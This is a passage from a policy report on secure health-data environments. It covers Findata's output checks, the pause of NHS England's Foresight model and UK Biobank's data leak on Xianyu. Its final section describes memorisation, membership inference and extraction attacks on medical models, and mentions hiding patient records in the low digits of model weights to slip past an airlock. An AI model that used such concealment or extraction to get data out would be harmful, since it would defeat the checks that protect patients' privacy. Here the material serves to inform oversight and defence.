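Section 52 of the Act makes Findata responsible for verifying that results are anonymous when users want to publish them. In practice, users prepare the results themselves, following Findata's instructions, and Findata spot-checks them because it lacks the staff to examine everything. If there is good reason, a permit may also let users anonymise the results alone and send them to Findata afterwards.

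Having researchers check their own results works tolerably for tables. *Incidence and associated factors of medication-related osteonecrosis of the jaw*, a registry study of Finnish breast cancer patients, gives some figures as ranges because researchers may not publish exact counts below five. The researchers could apply that rule themselves, and a spot check would catch most mistakes.

A model has no equivalent of the rule of five. In HIIT's November 2025 article *How to ensure anonymity of AI systems?*, Antti Honkela, a machine learning professor at the University of Helsinki, says Finnish law nonetheless requires AI systems developed on this data to be anonymous. The article is about experiments that tested how easily someone could tell from a model whose records it was trained on. Honkela's reading is reasonable, as is the same reading of the EHDS rule on downloads. But section 52 refers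 to results and does not mention models or how a developer could prove that one is anonymous.

No Findata decision on a request to take out a trained model appears to be public, nor does any rule for such requests. Models may still have left, because under a system of spot checks a developer could have decided that its model was anonymous and taken it out without Findata examining it.

The word "publish" adds to the uncertainty, because a company that puts the weights into its own product does not publish them in the ordinary sense. In its reform bill, the Finnish Government accepted that the wording was open to several interpretations, and that the section should distinguish between preparing anonymous results to take out of the environment and verifying that they are anonymous.

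Allowing checks after release is a particular problem with models. A researcher can correct a revealing number in a table before the article appears if Findata finds it soon after release. But by the time Findata finds that a model has memorised patients' records, the company may already have installed copies in fifty clinics, and revoking the permit would not recover them.

Findata already has the means to deal with this earlier. The Act requires permits to include whatever conditions are necessary to protect private interests, so Findata could require a developer to pass a specified privacy test before taking any weights out. Every applicant must also submit a plan for the data's life cycle, up to its destruction or archiving. Findata, or any later access body, could ask for a similar plan for the model, stating whether the applicant will want to take it out, who will hold copies, and what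 will happen to them when the permit ends.

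## Foresight: a model trained on England's patient records, then paused

No Findata decision on a trained model is public, but England has had a public dispute over one. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained Foresight, a generative model, on the coded medical histories of about 57 million people. They worked inside the secure environment of NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, and neither the records nor the model left it. NHS England still paused the project in May 2025, after GPs' representatives objected that the researchers had used records collected for Covid-19 research.

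### The pandemic GP dataset

Each GP practice in England is the data controller for its patients' records, as Ali explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026), so its partners decide who may use them and are legally accountable for the decision. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, NHS Digital, the agency that then managed national health datasets, began collecting coded records from practices across the country. According to a complaint the campaign group medConfidential made to the data protection regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the collection covers the entire coded GP history of every patient who has not registered an opt-out with their practice, and it was still running in July 2025.

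The data was restricted to Covid-19 purposes. A Professional Advisory Group advised on its use, with members from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union.

GP records are hard to replace for predicting disease. They include the years of prescriptions and minor complaints before a patient is ill enough to be referred to hospital, which is usually when a hospital record starts.

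### What the researchers built

A smaller predecessor of Foresight forecast a patient's next diagnoses largely from doctors' free-text notes. Five clinicians tested it on simulated patients, according to the paper *Foresight* (2022). The researchers tried it at two London hospital trusts, according to the announcement of the new model by NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre that supported the work.

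The new version works only with codes. Ellershaw (2025), a UCL member of the team, describes the method in slides for a talk called *Foresight*. The researchers turn each person's history into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of about 40,000. A token can stand for a diagnosis, an operation or a medicine. Other tokens record fixed facts about the person and mark the passing of time, including the calendar year, so the model can distinguish the winter of 2018 from the winter of 2020. The model is trained to predict the next token, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word.

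To make a forecast, a program gives the model one patient's history, adds the predicted next event to that history, and repeats. Because the model produces probabilities, repeated runs give different possible futures for the same patient. If a stroke occurs within a year in 30 of 1,000 runs, the estimated risk is 3%. Nobody has to choose in advance which disease the model will predict, and this generality later became the centre of the dispute.

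Accounts of the training data differ. Ellershaw gives about 8 billion medical events from 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives more than 10 billion events from the same number of people, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 13 billion from 51 million. The counts may come from different stages of the work, but none of the three documents explains the difference. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, lists 29 datasets, including maternity, mental health and talking therapy records, while Ellershaw's slides mention eight.

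The model has 243 million weights, compared with billions in a large language model. It uses the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open models, but according to Ellershaw's slides, the team started from random weights, so the model contained nothing that Meta's models had learned from text. The Observer's report by Ball, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (2025), less precisely described the project as using Llama 2 itself.

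Training took four days on eight Nvidia A10 chips. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing, which the poster describes as the first cluster of several graphics processors in NHS England's environment. NHS England states that neither company could see the data, the model or its outputs. Finland's Kapseli has no high-performance computing and would have struggled to host the same work. Many university departments could find this much computing, but they could not find the records elsewhere, so permission to use the records mattered far more than the hardware.

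### The announcement and the pause

The universities and their partners announced the pilot on 7 May 2025. NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* described the training set as NHS data "from which personal information has been stripped away". The science secretary, Peter Kyle, called the data anonymised. medConfidential rightly objected to both descriptions, because the records were only de-identified. Each patient's events stayed linked, so the dates on which a woman had three children would almost certainly single her out.

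On 29 May the Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the BMA and the RCGP, emailed NHS England to recommend that it pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused Foresight the same day, as Baroness Merron, a health minister, told the House of Lords in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025).

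Digital Health reported the pause on 4 June in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). David Wrigley of the BMA told the GPs' magazine Pulse that the committee had not known about the training and was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed. Kamila Hawthorne, then chair of the RCGP, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs wanted to be sure the data was not being used "beyond its scope".

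NHS England said its data protection officer would review the project and advise on any further action. It also promised the GPs that it would make such projects more visible, according to the 5 June minutes of its *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), which advises it on requests for data.

### How the project got its approval

Foresight ran under a data-sharing agreement, the English counterpart of a data permit, that NHS Digital had made in 2020 for a whole programme of research on Covid-19 and heart disease, rather than under an agreement of its own. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research institute, led the programme through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. NHS England's minutes of 12 June 2025 list 16 universities, including UCL and King's, as the data controllers, and HDR UK only as the applicant.

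Baroness Merron described the procedure in another answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). Every project needed the consent of the programme's Approvals and Oversight Board. NHS Digital, and later NHS England, had a representative on the board, and no project could proceed without that person's approval. The agreement also required the programme to keep a list of its projects and report on them every quarter.

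Independent advisers had reviewed the agreement but not the projects under it. NHS Digital's advisory group looked at the agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022. The Professional Advisory Group, which included the GPs' bodies, gave advice in June 2020 and July 2021. HDR UK's register lists Foresight as approved on 22 December 2023, almost two and a half years after the GPs' representatives had last considered the programme.

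Two months after that approval, NHS England told its new Advisory Group for Data about an amendment to the agreement. medConfidential searched the minutes and found no mention of an AI model. The group discussed Foresight on 15 May 2025, according to NHS England's minutes (2025), but the team had already announced it to the public.

So GP leaders could accurately say nobody had told them, and NHS England could say the project had gone through the agreed procedure. The data science centre published the project's title and a summary on its website, but NHS England's register of data uses, where a GP would be more likely to look, listed the programme without describing the model.

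medConfidential draws harsher conclusions. It points to NHS England's published assurance that the Professional Advisory Group reviews any application involving GP data. NHS England could reply that the application was the one made in 2020, which the group did see, but few GPs would read the assurance as covering a generative model proposed three years later. On this point the campaigners have the better argument.

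They also accuse HDR UK of deceiving NHS England and taking decisions that belonged to the universities or to NHS England. The first accusation is hard to reconcile with the minister's account, since NHS England's representative had to approve each project. According to medConfidential, HDR UK has said publicly that it responded to the group's concerns. NHS England says in its case study that the researchers gained access after "rigorous approval processes" that involved members of the public.

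The arrangement made sense in 2020, when researchers needed answers about a new virus within weeks and a full review of every study would have delayed them. It also shows how a permit can stop limiting what data is used for without anyone breaking its terms. The outside advisers examined a broad programme once, or a few times, and a smaller board then decided which projects belonged in it. By April 2025 the programme had 71 projects, according to the list the minister gave to Parliament (medConfidential puts the total above 100). Four of the 71 titles do not mention Covid-19, including one on regional inequalities in heart disease. Many other projects use the pandemic mainly to compare the periods before and after it.

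An EHDS permit would leave less room for this, because it must describe the purpose in detail and the access body must publish it. But an access body that wrote the purpose as "research on the effects of Covid-19" could end up in the same position.

### Was it Covid-19 research?

The Foresight team wrote in the register that the pandemic had shown how badly health services needed to know who was vulnerable, for instance to decide whom to vaccinate first. Researchers had built many models in response, but each predicted one narrow outcome, such as a Covid-19 patient's risk of dying after admission to hospital, and was of little help with other questions. The team argued that a model trained on everyone's whole medical history could make predictions quickly in the next pandemic and help answer "what if" questions about the last one.

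There is also a scientific reason to include diseases with no obvious link to the virus. Covid-19 harmed people indirectly, through cancelled operations and missed diagnoses, and a study limited to infections would not detect this harm. Under Ellershaw's evaluation plan, which follows this reasoning, the team would test predictions for about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection and over the whole of 2023. It would also compare Foresight with a simpler statistical method that ignores the order of events, and check whether accuracy varied by age, sex and ethnicity.

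The slides repeat that the data was available only for Covid-19 research, and that the model and its predictions remained under the same agreement. This is probably the team's best defence. If nobody may use the model for anything except Covid-19 research, its ability to predict arthritis does not break the promise made to GPs.

The GPs objected to the training itself. They had supplied records for Covid-19 research and found that someone had used them to build a general-purpose system. According to medConfidential, the justification offered in 2025 was that a Covid-only project approved in 2020 permitted the training of a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks) from 2023 onwards. In its view, the Covid-19 exception had become an exception for everything inside HDR UK.

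The team's own descriptions partly support this. In the register, the researchers anticipated benefits from "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", such as screening people for disease and simulating clinical trials of medicines. They also presented the work as serving the government's ambition to build British foundation models. The first aim on Ellershaw's slides is to show that the NHS can train AI models on national data at scale, and the second is to test predictions of Covid-19 outcomes. NHS England's case study says the team hopes to "expand use cases beyond COVID-19-related research".

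No independent adviser ruled on whether Foresight met the Covid-19 condition. The closest thing to a ruling came on 12 June 2025, when NHS England asked the Advisory Group for Data about the last eight projects waiting to start under the agreement. According to medConfidential, those projects had already passed the programme's own approval process.

| Subject of the project | The advisory group's view |
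|---|---|
| Heart disease and cancer screening among people with severe mental illness, and the pandemic's effect | Supported |
| Emergency visits for dental problems | Not supported: Covid-19 not central enough |
| Use of care by patients with an irregular heartbeat, before and after the pandemic | Supported |
| The pandemic's effect on stroke and dementia | Supported |
| Statin and anticoagulant prescriptions among stroke survivors | Not supported: Covid-19 not central enough |
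| Simulation of how doctors detect and manage aortic disease | Not supported: Covid-19 added to a wider project |
| Unequal heart attack care during the pandemic | Supported |
| Hospital use in the last year of life | Not supported: purpose too broad |

medConfidential reported that the group had rejected the majority, but the minutes show an even split. Some of the refusals were close too. Two members would have supported the dental project, and two the aortic one.

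The group's test was whether Covid-19 was central to the project. The stroke and dementia study aimed to improve models that predict both diseases, and it still passed, with a request that the researchers concentrate on the Covid-19 aspects. Prediction itself was therefore acceptable. Foresight looks more like the projects that failed, because its usefulness in a pandemic came from its usefulness for almost everything. A narrower version, trained only to predict what happens to people after an infection, would probably have passed.

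The members had little information about AI in the eight projects, so they asked whether any would use it and suggested that NHS England find out. Several of the projects involved building models, and the group advised the data controllers to make this clear in each application and to consider any commercial interest. It also advised them to know what people use the models' outputs for after a project ends, which goes beyond checking the purpose at the start. The minutes contain no explanation of how 16 universities would do this.

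### A pause without a published verdict

The environment worked as intended. NHS England states that the data and the trained model remain inside it. medConfidential, the project's most persistent critic, agrees, and understands that the model sits in a locked folder under NHS England's active control. This made the project easy to pause, because NHS England had one copy to deal with, in a system it ran, and did not need to ask hospitals or companies to delete anything.

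But the secure environment could not have caught the problem the GPs complained about. Its logs would have shown approved researchers training an approved model on records they were allowed to use. A secure environment can record what people do with data, but a person has to decide whether that use fits the data's intended purpose.

medConfidential complained to the ICO on 6 July 2025, asking whether the use of the records had broken the Data Protection Act. The ICO does not appear to have published any finding. The only public sign of activity is *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), the ICO's response of 26 September to a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. The ICO withheld part of the information.

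Foresight remains paused, as far as the public record shows. NHS England gave the advisory group a confidential update in August 2025 (NHS England, minutes of 7 August 2025), but no outcome of the data protection officer's review seems to be public. medConfidential wrote in 2026 that the team had still not submitted the project for approval.

The researchers released a preprint, a paper made available before peer review, in August 2026. medConfidential reports that the paper contains no results from the secure environment because the team had not requested an output check on any before the pause. The group asks on what basis the researchers and two government ministers had praised the model in May 2025. It argues that either the team can produce checked results, or the praise had no basis, or the researchers talked about unchecked results and so ignored the Five Safes.

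That criticism may be too strict for the announcement, which mostly described what the model could do one day, but it is fair for anyone who presented the model as a success. There is also a gap in output checking, which can stop files from leaving the secure environment but cannot stop researchers from telling a press officer that what they saw on screen looked promising. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a model trained on 57 million histories predicts disease better than a much simpler method, or weigh its benefits against the GPs' objections.

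The pause also left open what will happen to the weights. NHS England could resume the work for Covid-19 research, seek a new legal basis for wider use, or delete the model. The model becomes less useful the longer the review goes on, because its records stop in December 2023. medConfidential says the team never worked out how to show that the model holds no personal data, which it would have to do before taking the weights out.

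### New rules for the same records

The government has since widened access to the pandemic GP dataset by another route. It used a direction, a legal instruction from the health secretary that requires NHS England to collect or analyse data. In November 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care was planning a direction called "GP Data for Consented Research", despite concerns from doctors' representatives, according to a Digital Health report excerpted on MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee* page. The Directions of February 2026 opened the GP records to studies whose participants have agreed to take part.

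The change mainly benefits large research cohorts such as UK Biobank, which has followed volunteers for years and whose own data has ended up outside its controls. Participants in these cohorts had agreed to share their health records, but researchers were long frustrated that they could not get the GP part.

Consent addresses the GPs' complaint better than a Covid-19 purpose did, since each participant has at least agreed to research. But that agreement may not cover AI training. Someone who joined a cohort fifteen years ago may have signed a form that allowed "health research" in general terms, when nobody was training generative models on medical histories. Developers will interpret such wording broadly, and an access body will have to decide case by case whether a participant would be surprised by this use of their records.

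The Directions would not have covered Foresight, because almost none of the 57 million people had given consent of this kind. Training only on volunteers would also defeat part of the project's purpose. The researchers wanted data on the whole population so that the model could learn about rare diseases and small ethnic groups, and volunteers tend to be healthier and better off than other people.

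The larger change is the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), which the government announced in April 2025, a month before Foresight became public. It is meant to give researchers a single point of access to national health data, with up to £600 million of funding. medConfidential, which notes that the funding covers only five years, fears that HDRS will encourage more projects like Foresight. It sees HDR UK's conduct as an early example of what happens when a research body can decide on access to GP records.

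A single service could have prevented some of what went wrong. The GPs learned about the model from an announcement partly because a consortium, a board and NHS England each handled part of the approval, and there were two separate public registers. If one body decided on each project and published the decision in one place, anyone could see a team's plan to train a general model on GP data and object before training began.

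It is less certain whether GPs would still have a say. Ali describes a proposal to move control over patient records from clinicians to politicians, and medConfidential reports that the health secretary wanted to take decisions about GP data himself. Ministers have a legitimate interest in the records, but they also want Britain to lead in medical AI, and two supplied quotes for the Foresight announcement. A body that answers to them would need advisers who can refuse a popular project.

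For now, the purpose restriction still applies to everyone who has not joined a consented study. A team that wanted to train a second Foresight on the whole population's GP records would have to show that Covid-19 was central to the work, or persuade the health secretary to issue another direction.

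## How secure environments keep data in, and how UK Biobank's data got out

NHS England could pause Foresight in a day because the records and the model were in one place under its control. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, also ran a secure environment, yet in April 2026 people were offering its data for sale on a Chinese online marketplace. The weak point was how files could leave the environment.

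### From login to airlock

Once the stroke company has its permit, its staff each log in to a typical secure environment with a personal account, usually using a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. The second proof keeps out a stranger who has found the password, but it does little to stop an employee from lending a colleague the account, because the employee can read out the code too.

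After logging in, users see a desktop in a window on their own laptop. The records stay on the operator's servers, and the laptop receives only a picture of the screen. The operator switches off copying, printing and saving between the servers and the laptop, and gives each project its own workspace so that users cannot open another project's data. A user can still photograph the screen. At 50 patients to a screen, copying the data on all two million patients would take 40,000 photographs, but a single photograph could reveal a neighbour's record.

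The workspace has no open connection to the internet, so users cannot upload records to a cloud drive or paste them into a public chatbot, and a malicious program cannot send them to its author. The company cannot download its tools directly either, so operators usually keep a library of approved software and examine anything else on request. Users can still misuse approved software, since any statistics package can save a full copy of the patient table under the name "results".

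The operator also logs who opened which files and what they ran. These records help investigators and may deter people who know about them. But operators mostly read the logs after the event, and if someone has borrowed an account, the log shows the account holder's name instead of theirs.

That leaves one way out for files, often called an airlock. The user places a file in a holding area, where a member of staff or a program does the output check and then releases or refuses the file. An airlock should catch a patient table renamed "results", provided the checker opens the file and understands what is in it. It also depends on the other barriers, because someone stealing a table would not submit it for checking if they could email it.

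### Three designs

In the most common design, users can see individual records, but an airlock controls what they take out. NHS England's environment works this way, as do those of two British research programmes. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes an airlock and a mix of automated and manual controls, and Genomics England, the government-owned company that holds a library of patients' genomes, has an airlock for exports. Seeing the records helps developers find the causes of errors. If the stroke model keeps failing on patients from one hospital, the company can open their histories and might find, for example, that the hospital recorded strokes under an outdated code.

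University of Oxford researchers helped to develop OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English GP records during the pandemic. Researchers using it never see individual patients' records. They write their program using made-up records with the same layout as the real ones, then send it to run where the real data is held. They get back summary results that staff have checked. Someone who borrowed an account could submit a program but could not browse the records or save a copy.

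In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security at UK Biobank*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute recommends investing in platforms of this kind because they make it easier to see and trace what researchers do. But AI developers could not look at the data of patients their model gets wrong. Someone would also still have to check the weights of a model trained by remote code, since they are an output.

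From 2012, UK Biobank sent approved researchers a copy of the data they needed. Their institutions signed a contract to keep it secure and delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud system, the Research Analysis Platform, for whole genome sequences, which were too large to send. Researchers could still download almost everything else.

In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for all its data and marked its own files there as non-downloadable. Researchers still needed to take out their results, so UK Biobank let them download any file they had made themselves, and nobody checked those files first.

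| | Workspace with an airlock | OpenSAFELY | UK Biobank, August 2024 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users see individual records? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can users download the original files? | No | No | Only with an exemption |
| Does anyone check files that users have made? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What could someone do with a borrowed account? | Read records | Submit programs | Read records and take copies |

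### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's findings in June. UK Biobank staff looked at more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Nearly all offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records.

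One listing advertised tables on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer and got the seller to send screenshots. They traced the screenshots to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital, since the participant codes in a dataset can show which project received it. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's account, exported the data and put it up for sale.

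UK Biobank traced another listing to Tongji Hospital after a company that monitors the internet on its behalf obtained a sample. The hospital's lead researcher gave a similar explanation, that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

The remaining listing included a screenshot of codes that UK Biobank had issued to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset that the lead researcher in Beijing obtained from the seller came from a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. By June UK Biobank still had no clear explanation of how the Beijing codes had ended up in the listing.

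UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people modified the data on the platform and then exported it. The platform blocked downloads of the files that UK Biobank had supplied, but it allowed users to export new files made from them, which it treated as the users' own work. Researchers had agreed in their contracts not to do this, and their training covered it, but no technical barrier prevented it.

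This account depends heavily on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, which could verify little of it. The Second Xiangya project also held copies it had downloaded in earlier years, so the platform was not the only possible source. In June UK Biobank was still reviewing the platform's logs, which go back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete. All five committee members held positions on UK Biobank's board or committees, though they appointed an outside risk expert. The expert pointed out that UK Biobank's monitoring had not detected any of the listings, and that without the tip-off it might never have known about them.

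### Sanctions and repairs

UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals from its data, and said it might reconsider the last two bans when its investigation ends. Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. British minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the government did not believe anyone had bought the data (Hallam, 2026, *UK*, Deutsche Welle). The ICO is also looking into whether someone outside UK Biobank committed a criminal offence.

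Researchers who had done nothing wrong bore the heaviest consequences. At the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform to everybody on 23 April, interrupting analyses that were running, and emailed more than 28,000 researchers. It expected to reopen in early May, but its chief executive, Collins, later gave September as the target in *UKB-RAP* (2026). On 22 October he announced that an outside security firm had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for the government and the health data providers, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester has invited its researchers to hear about a staged reopening on 16 December (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

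UK Biobank's board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. Several concern management, such as telling the board about an incident within 24 hours and being able to contact every participant on the same day. The most important technical recommendation is an airlock. At first, researchers will be able to analyse data but not download any results. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand, and UK Biobank hopes to have an automated system by early 2027.

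UK Biobank already knew that it needed output checks. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England that its researchers would not get GP data through the platform until these checks were in place, and it was buying an automated system when the listings appeared. It had not introduced manual checks in the meantime because it estimated that they would take more than 80 full-time staff. Findata also lacks the staff to check every result, so it checks only some.

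### Copies already outside

An airlock does not protect data that institutions have already downloaded. UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the change in 2024. Some 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their copies, although their contracts have expired. About 200 more have exemptions that let them keep working with downloaded data, typically until the end of 2026. The committee wants UK Biobank to demand confirmation of deletion from finished projects and audit a selection of them, which its contracts allow.

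An audit can find a forgotten folder on a university server, but it cannot rule out that a former student kept a copy. Any of these institutions could also train a model on its copy, with no log of the training and no airlock to stop the weights from leaving. Their contracts limit them to the approved research, but UK Biobank would have to learn about the model from a publication, an annual report or a whistleblower.

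Some of the downloaded data has ended up on the open internet by accident. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and researchers usually put it on a code-sharing site such as GitHub. If the data files are in the same folder as the code, a careless upload publishes both. Collins (2026) told participants in March that UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022 and has since found more. It now searches these sites daily and requires researchers to run their code through a checking tool before publishing it.

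The number of these exposures is uncertain. Collins wrote only that they involved a "small proportion" of researchers, and the Oversight Committee gave no figure. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reported that UK Biobank had confirmed "dozens of occasions". Rocher puts the number of public leaks in the past year in the hundreds. The two estimates may count different things, because one careless upload can contain many files and other people can copy it. Neither comes with a published list, so they can't be compared.

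Collins stressed that nobody had identified a participant against their will. The Guardian had matched one volunteer to her record, but only with details she had provided. This is limited reassurance, because the data on sale might include sex, month and year of birth, and dates of attendance, as Murray told Parliament. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so on average about 700 participants share a sex and a month and year of birth. They attended over roughly four years, so often only one of the 700 would have attended on a particular day. A husband who remembered when his wife went to the assessment centre could probably find her row without her cooperation.

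### The same rules under the EHDS

Article 73 of the EHDS regulation would have ruled out the way UK Biobank ran its platform. Access bodies may provide data under a permit only through a secure environment, so the EHDS will not start, as UK Biobank's platform did, with twelve years of copies already downloaded. The environment must admit only the people named in the permit, give each a unique identity, and show them only the data that the permit covers. The operator must use state-of-the-art measures against unauthorised reading, copying and removal, and keep access logs for at least a year. The access body must review downloads and arrange regular audits, including some by outside auditors.

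An access body would therefore have had to examine the tables that left UK Biobank's platform. Giving each user a unique identity would not have stopped the researchers from lending their accounts, although an auditor might notice one account logged in from two places at once.

The regulation leaves open whether users should see individual records, so an access body could apparently adopt either the usual workspace or a system like OpenSAFELY. TEHDAS2 has drafted a technical specification for secure environments. The Commission's binding requirements must also cover the tools available to users, which may matter to AI developers as much as the security rules.

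### What AI training changes

Training a large model takes many processors running for days or weeks, and environments built for statistics, such as Finland's Kapseli, lack that computing power. Eight chips were enough to train Foresight, and NHS England brought them to the data. Researchers who analyse medical images objected to working only on UK Biobank's platform, and UK Biobank created its exemptions partly in response. Its *Applying for a data access exemption* mentions specialised software that the platform lacks and prohibitive costs for some cloud analyses.

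In the Science Media Centre's collection, Louise Thomas, a professor of metabolic imaging at the University of Westminster, defended the exemptions. She said that models can take months to develop and run even on a graphics processor, that this is not feasible on the platform, and that the work will stop without exemptions. Thomas acknowledges that she has an interest, but her objection is serious. An access body that insists on keeping data inside has to pay for the computing or pass on the bill. Otherwise it will lose the research or start granting exceptions.

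AI developers also bring in more software than statisticians, who may need one or two standard packages. A model developer typically relies on dozens of open-source libraries and perhaps a model that somebody else has trained. Developers often bundle all this into a container, which holds a program and everything it needs to run. The platform supported UK Biobank users' own containers, and according to UK Biobank they could import datasets of any type or size.

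Nobody can read a bundle like that line by line. With the internet blocked, a malicious library could not send patients' records out, but it could write some of them into a file that the developer later exports in good faith. Imported datasets carry the older risk that someone will use them to identify patients. In *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, UK Biobank promises controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

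The biggest change is a strict limit on the size of files people can take off the platform, which Collins announced to participants when UK Biobank closed it. This is a sensible precaution for ordinary results, since a table for a journal article takes up a few kilobytes, while a table with 100 one-byte entries on each of 500,000 people takes up 50 megabytes. But a model the size of Foresight has 243 million weights, which at two bytes each take up about 490 megabytes. A limit high enough to let the model out would also let out a table of participant data almost ten times as large as that one.

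Software can confirm that a weights file works as a model, but the file could still contain hidden data. A dishonest user could store patients' records in the last digits of the weights, and the exported model would still estimate stroke risk well because changing those digits barely affects its predictions.

A model can also leak records unintentionally. The Oversight Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on UK Biobank data to reproduce that data. It called for a quicker review of the risk, as part of wider research into whether people could identify participants.

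### Was it only UK Biobank?

People who run secure environments can reply that the breach discredits only one permissive platform. Jefferson and Smith (2026) make a careful version of this argument for HDR UK in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*. They write that most secure environments for health data check outputs systematically, and that UK Biobank had fallen behind good practice by relying more on contracts than on technical controls. Jefferson directs DARE UK, a programme that helps develop such environments.

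UK Biobank expects that a breach of this kind will no longer be possible once it has an output check. For tables, that is reasonable. Even a tired checker would probably have stopped the data that appeared on Xianyu, a table with a row for each of 500,000 people.

But UK Biobank also believed that it was following the Five Safes, a set of questions that leaves each organisation to judge its own answers. Under safe outputs, it reviewed researchers' publications, which is different from checking the files they took away. medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) pointed out in March, before the listings came to light, that UK Biobank seemed to have no output checking and that no independent body had assessed it against the framework.

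Jefferson and Smith accept much of this. The United Kingdom has around 100 secure environments for health data and no mandatory standard for them, so nobody can be sure how many others have a similar gap. They want independent accreditation. Scotland already has it for its safe havens, and Finland requires it of every environment except Findata's own. In July the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The guidance sets expectations for major holders of genomic data on secure environments, international access and protective security, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026).

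Jefferson and Smith also report that the vast majority of British environments check outputs by hand. An accreditor would have noticed that UK Biobank had no airlock, but would find it harder to judge whether airlock staff who are good at reading tables can check their first file of model weights.

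## How trained models retain patient records, and how much can be recovered

Training can leave traces of individual patients in a model's weights, so before releasing a file of weights, airlock staff need to know what someone could learn from it about the patients in the training data. Researchers have spent about ten years developing ways to find those traces, mostly by attacking models.

### Why a model fits some patients individually

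The stroke company's data might include a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure who had a stroke in 2019. Thousands of other patients resemble him, and training on their records is enough for the model to give him a high risk. It would predict his stroke about as well without his record. The data might also include a 46-year-old woman with normal blood pressure and a very rare clotting disorder who had a stroke. No other patient in the data resembles her, so a model trained without her record would give her a low risk, and its loss on her record (the error that training is designed to reduce) would be high. Training can lower that loss only by fitting the weights to her record specifically. This is memorisation, a model's retention of details of particular training records, as distinct from general patterns.

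In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found that, for image classifiers, the images easiest to identify as training data were mostly ones on which a model would have had a high loss if it had not been trained on them.

In a small dataset, more patients are like the woman, with no close match. Among 1,000 people, even the man of 70 may not have one. More passes through the data also increase retention, because once a model has learned the general patterns, further passes mostly fit it to individuals. The loss then keeps falling on the training patients but not on anyone else, which is known as overfitting. A patient whose record appears ten times causes ten times as many adjustments. A larger model has more weights available to fit exceptions. Patients with similar records are better protected, since adding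 one more such record barely changes the model.

### What an attacker could learn

The mildest privacy breach is learning that a person was in the training data. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out that this may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population. But one existing model predicts from blood tests how well a cancer treatment will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so learning that a person was included reveals their diagnosis.

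An attacker might also infer something about a patient in the training data, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, but this is hard to distinguish from ordinary medical prediction. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A model should suggest tuberculosis if the patient has weight loss and a cough. If it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, because a similar patient in the training data had the disease, it has disclosed that patient's diagnosis.

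The worst case is extraction, the recovery of the record itself. It is easiest to demonstrate with language models, because a copied sentence is easy to recognise. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, further trained existing language models on 10,000 inpatient records from a Connecticut hospital system to help with diagnosis. The models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the American legal category for identifiable health data. In 200 outputs they read, the researchers also found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships and treatments.

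Another of their tests used Me-LLaMA, a medical language model whose training data included hospital records. Given 50 tokens (words or parts of words) as a prompt, it reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens from the records about 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a general model. Larger models and longer prompts led to more copying.

An access body would have removed the names before training, which would have prevented some of this, but it would have left in a sentence about a patient's son finding her on the kitchen floor. The company that wanted five million discharge letters for its drafting assistant therefore poses a greater risk of extraction than the stroke company, whose data is codes and measurements.

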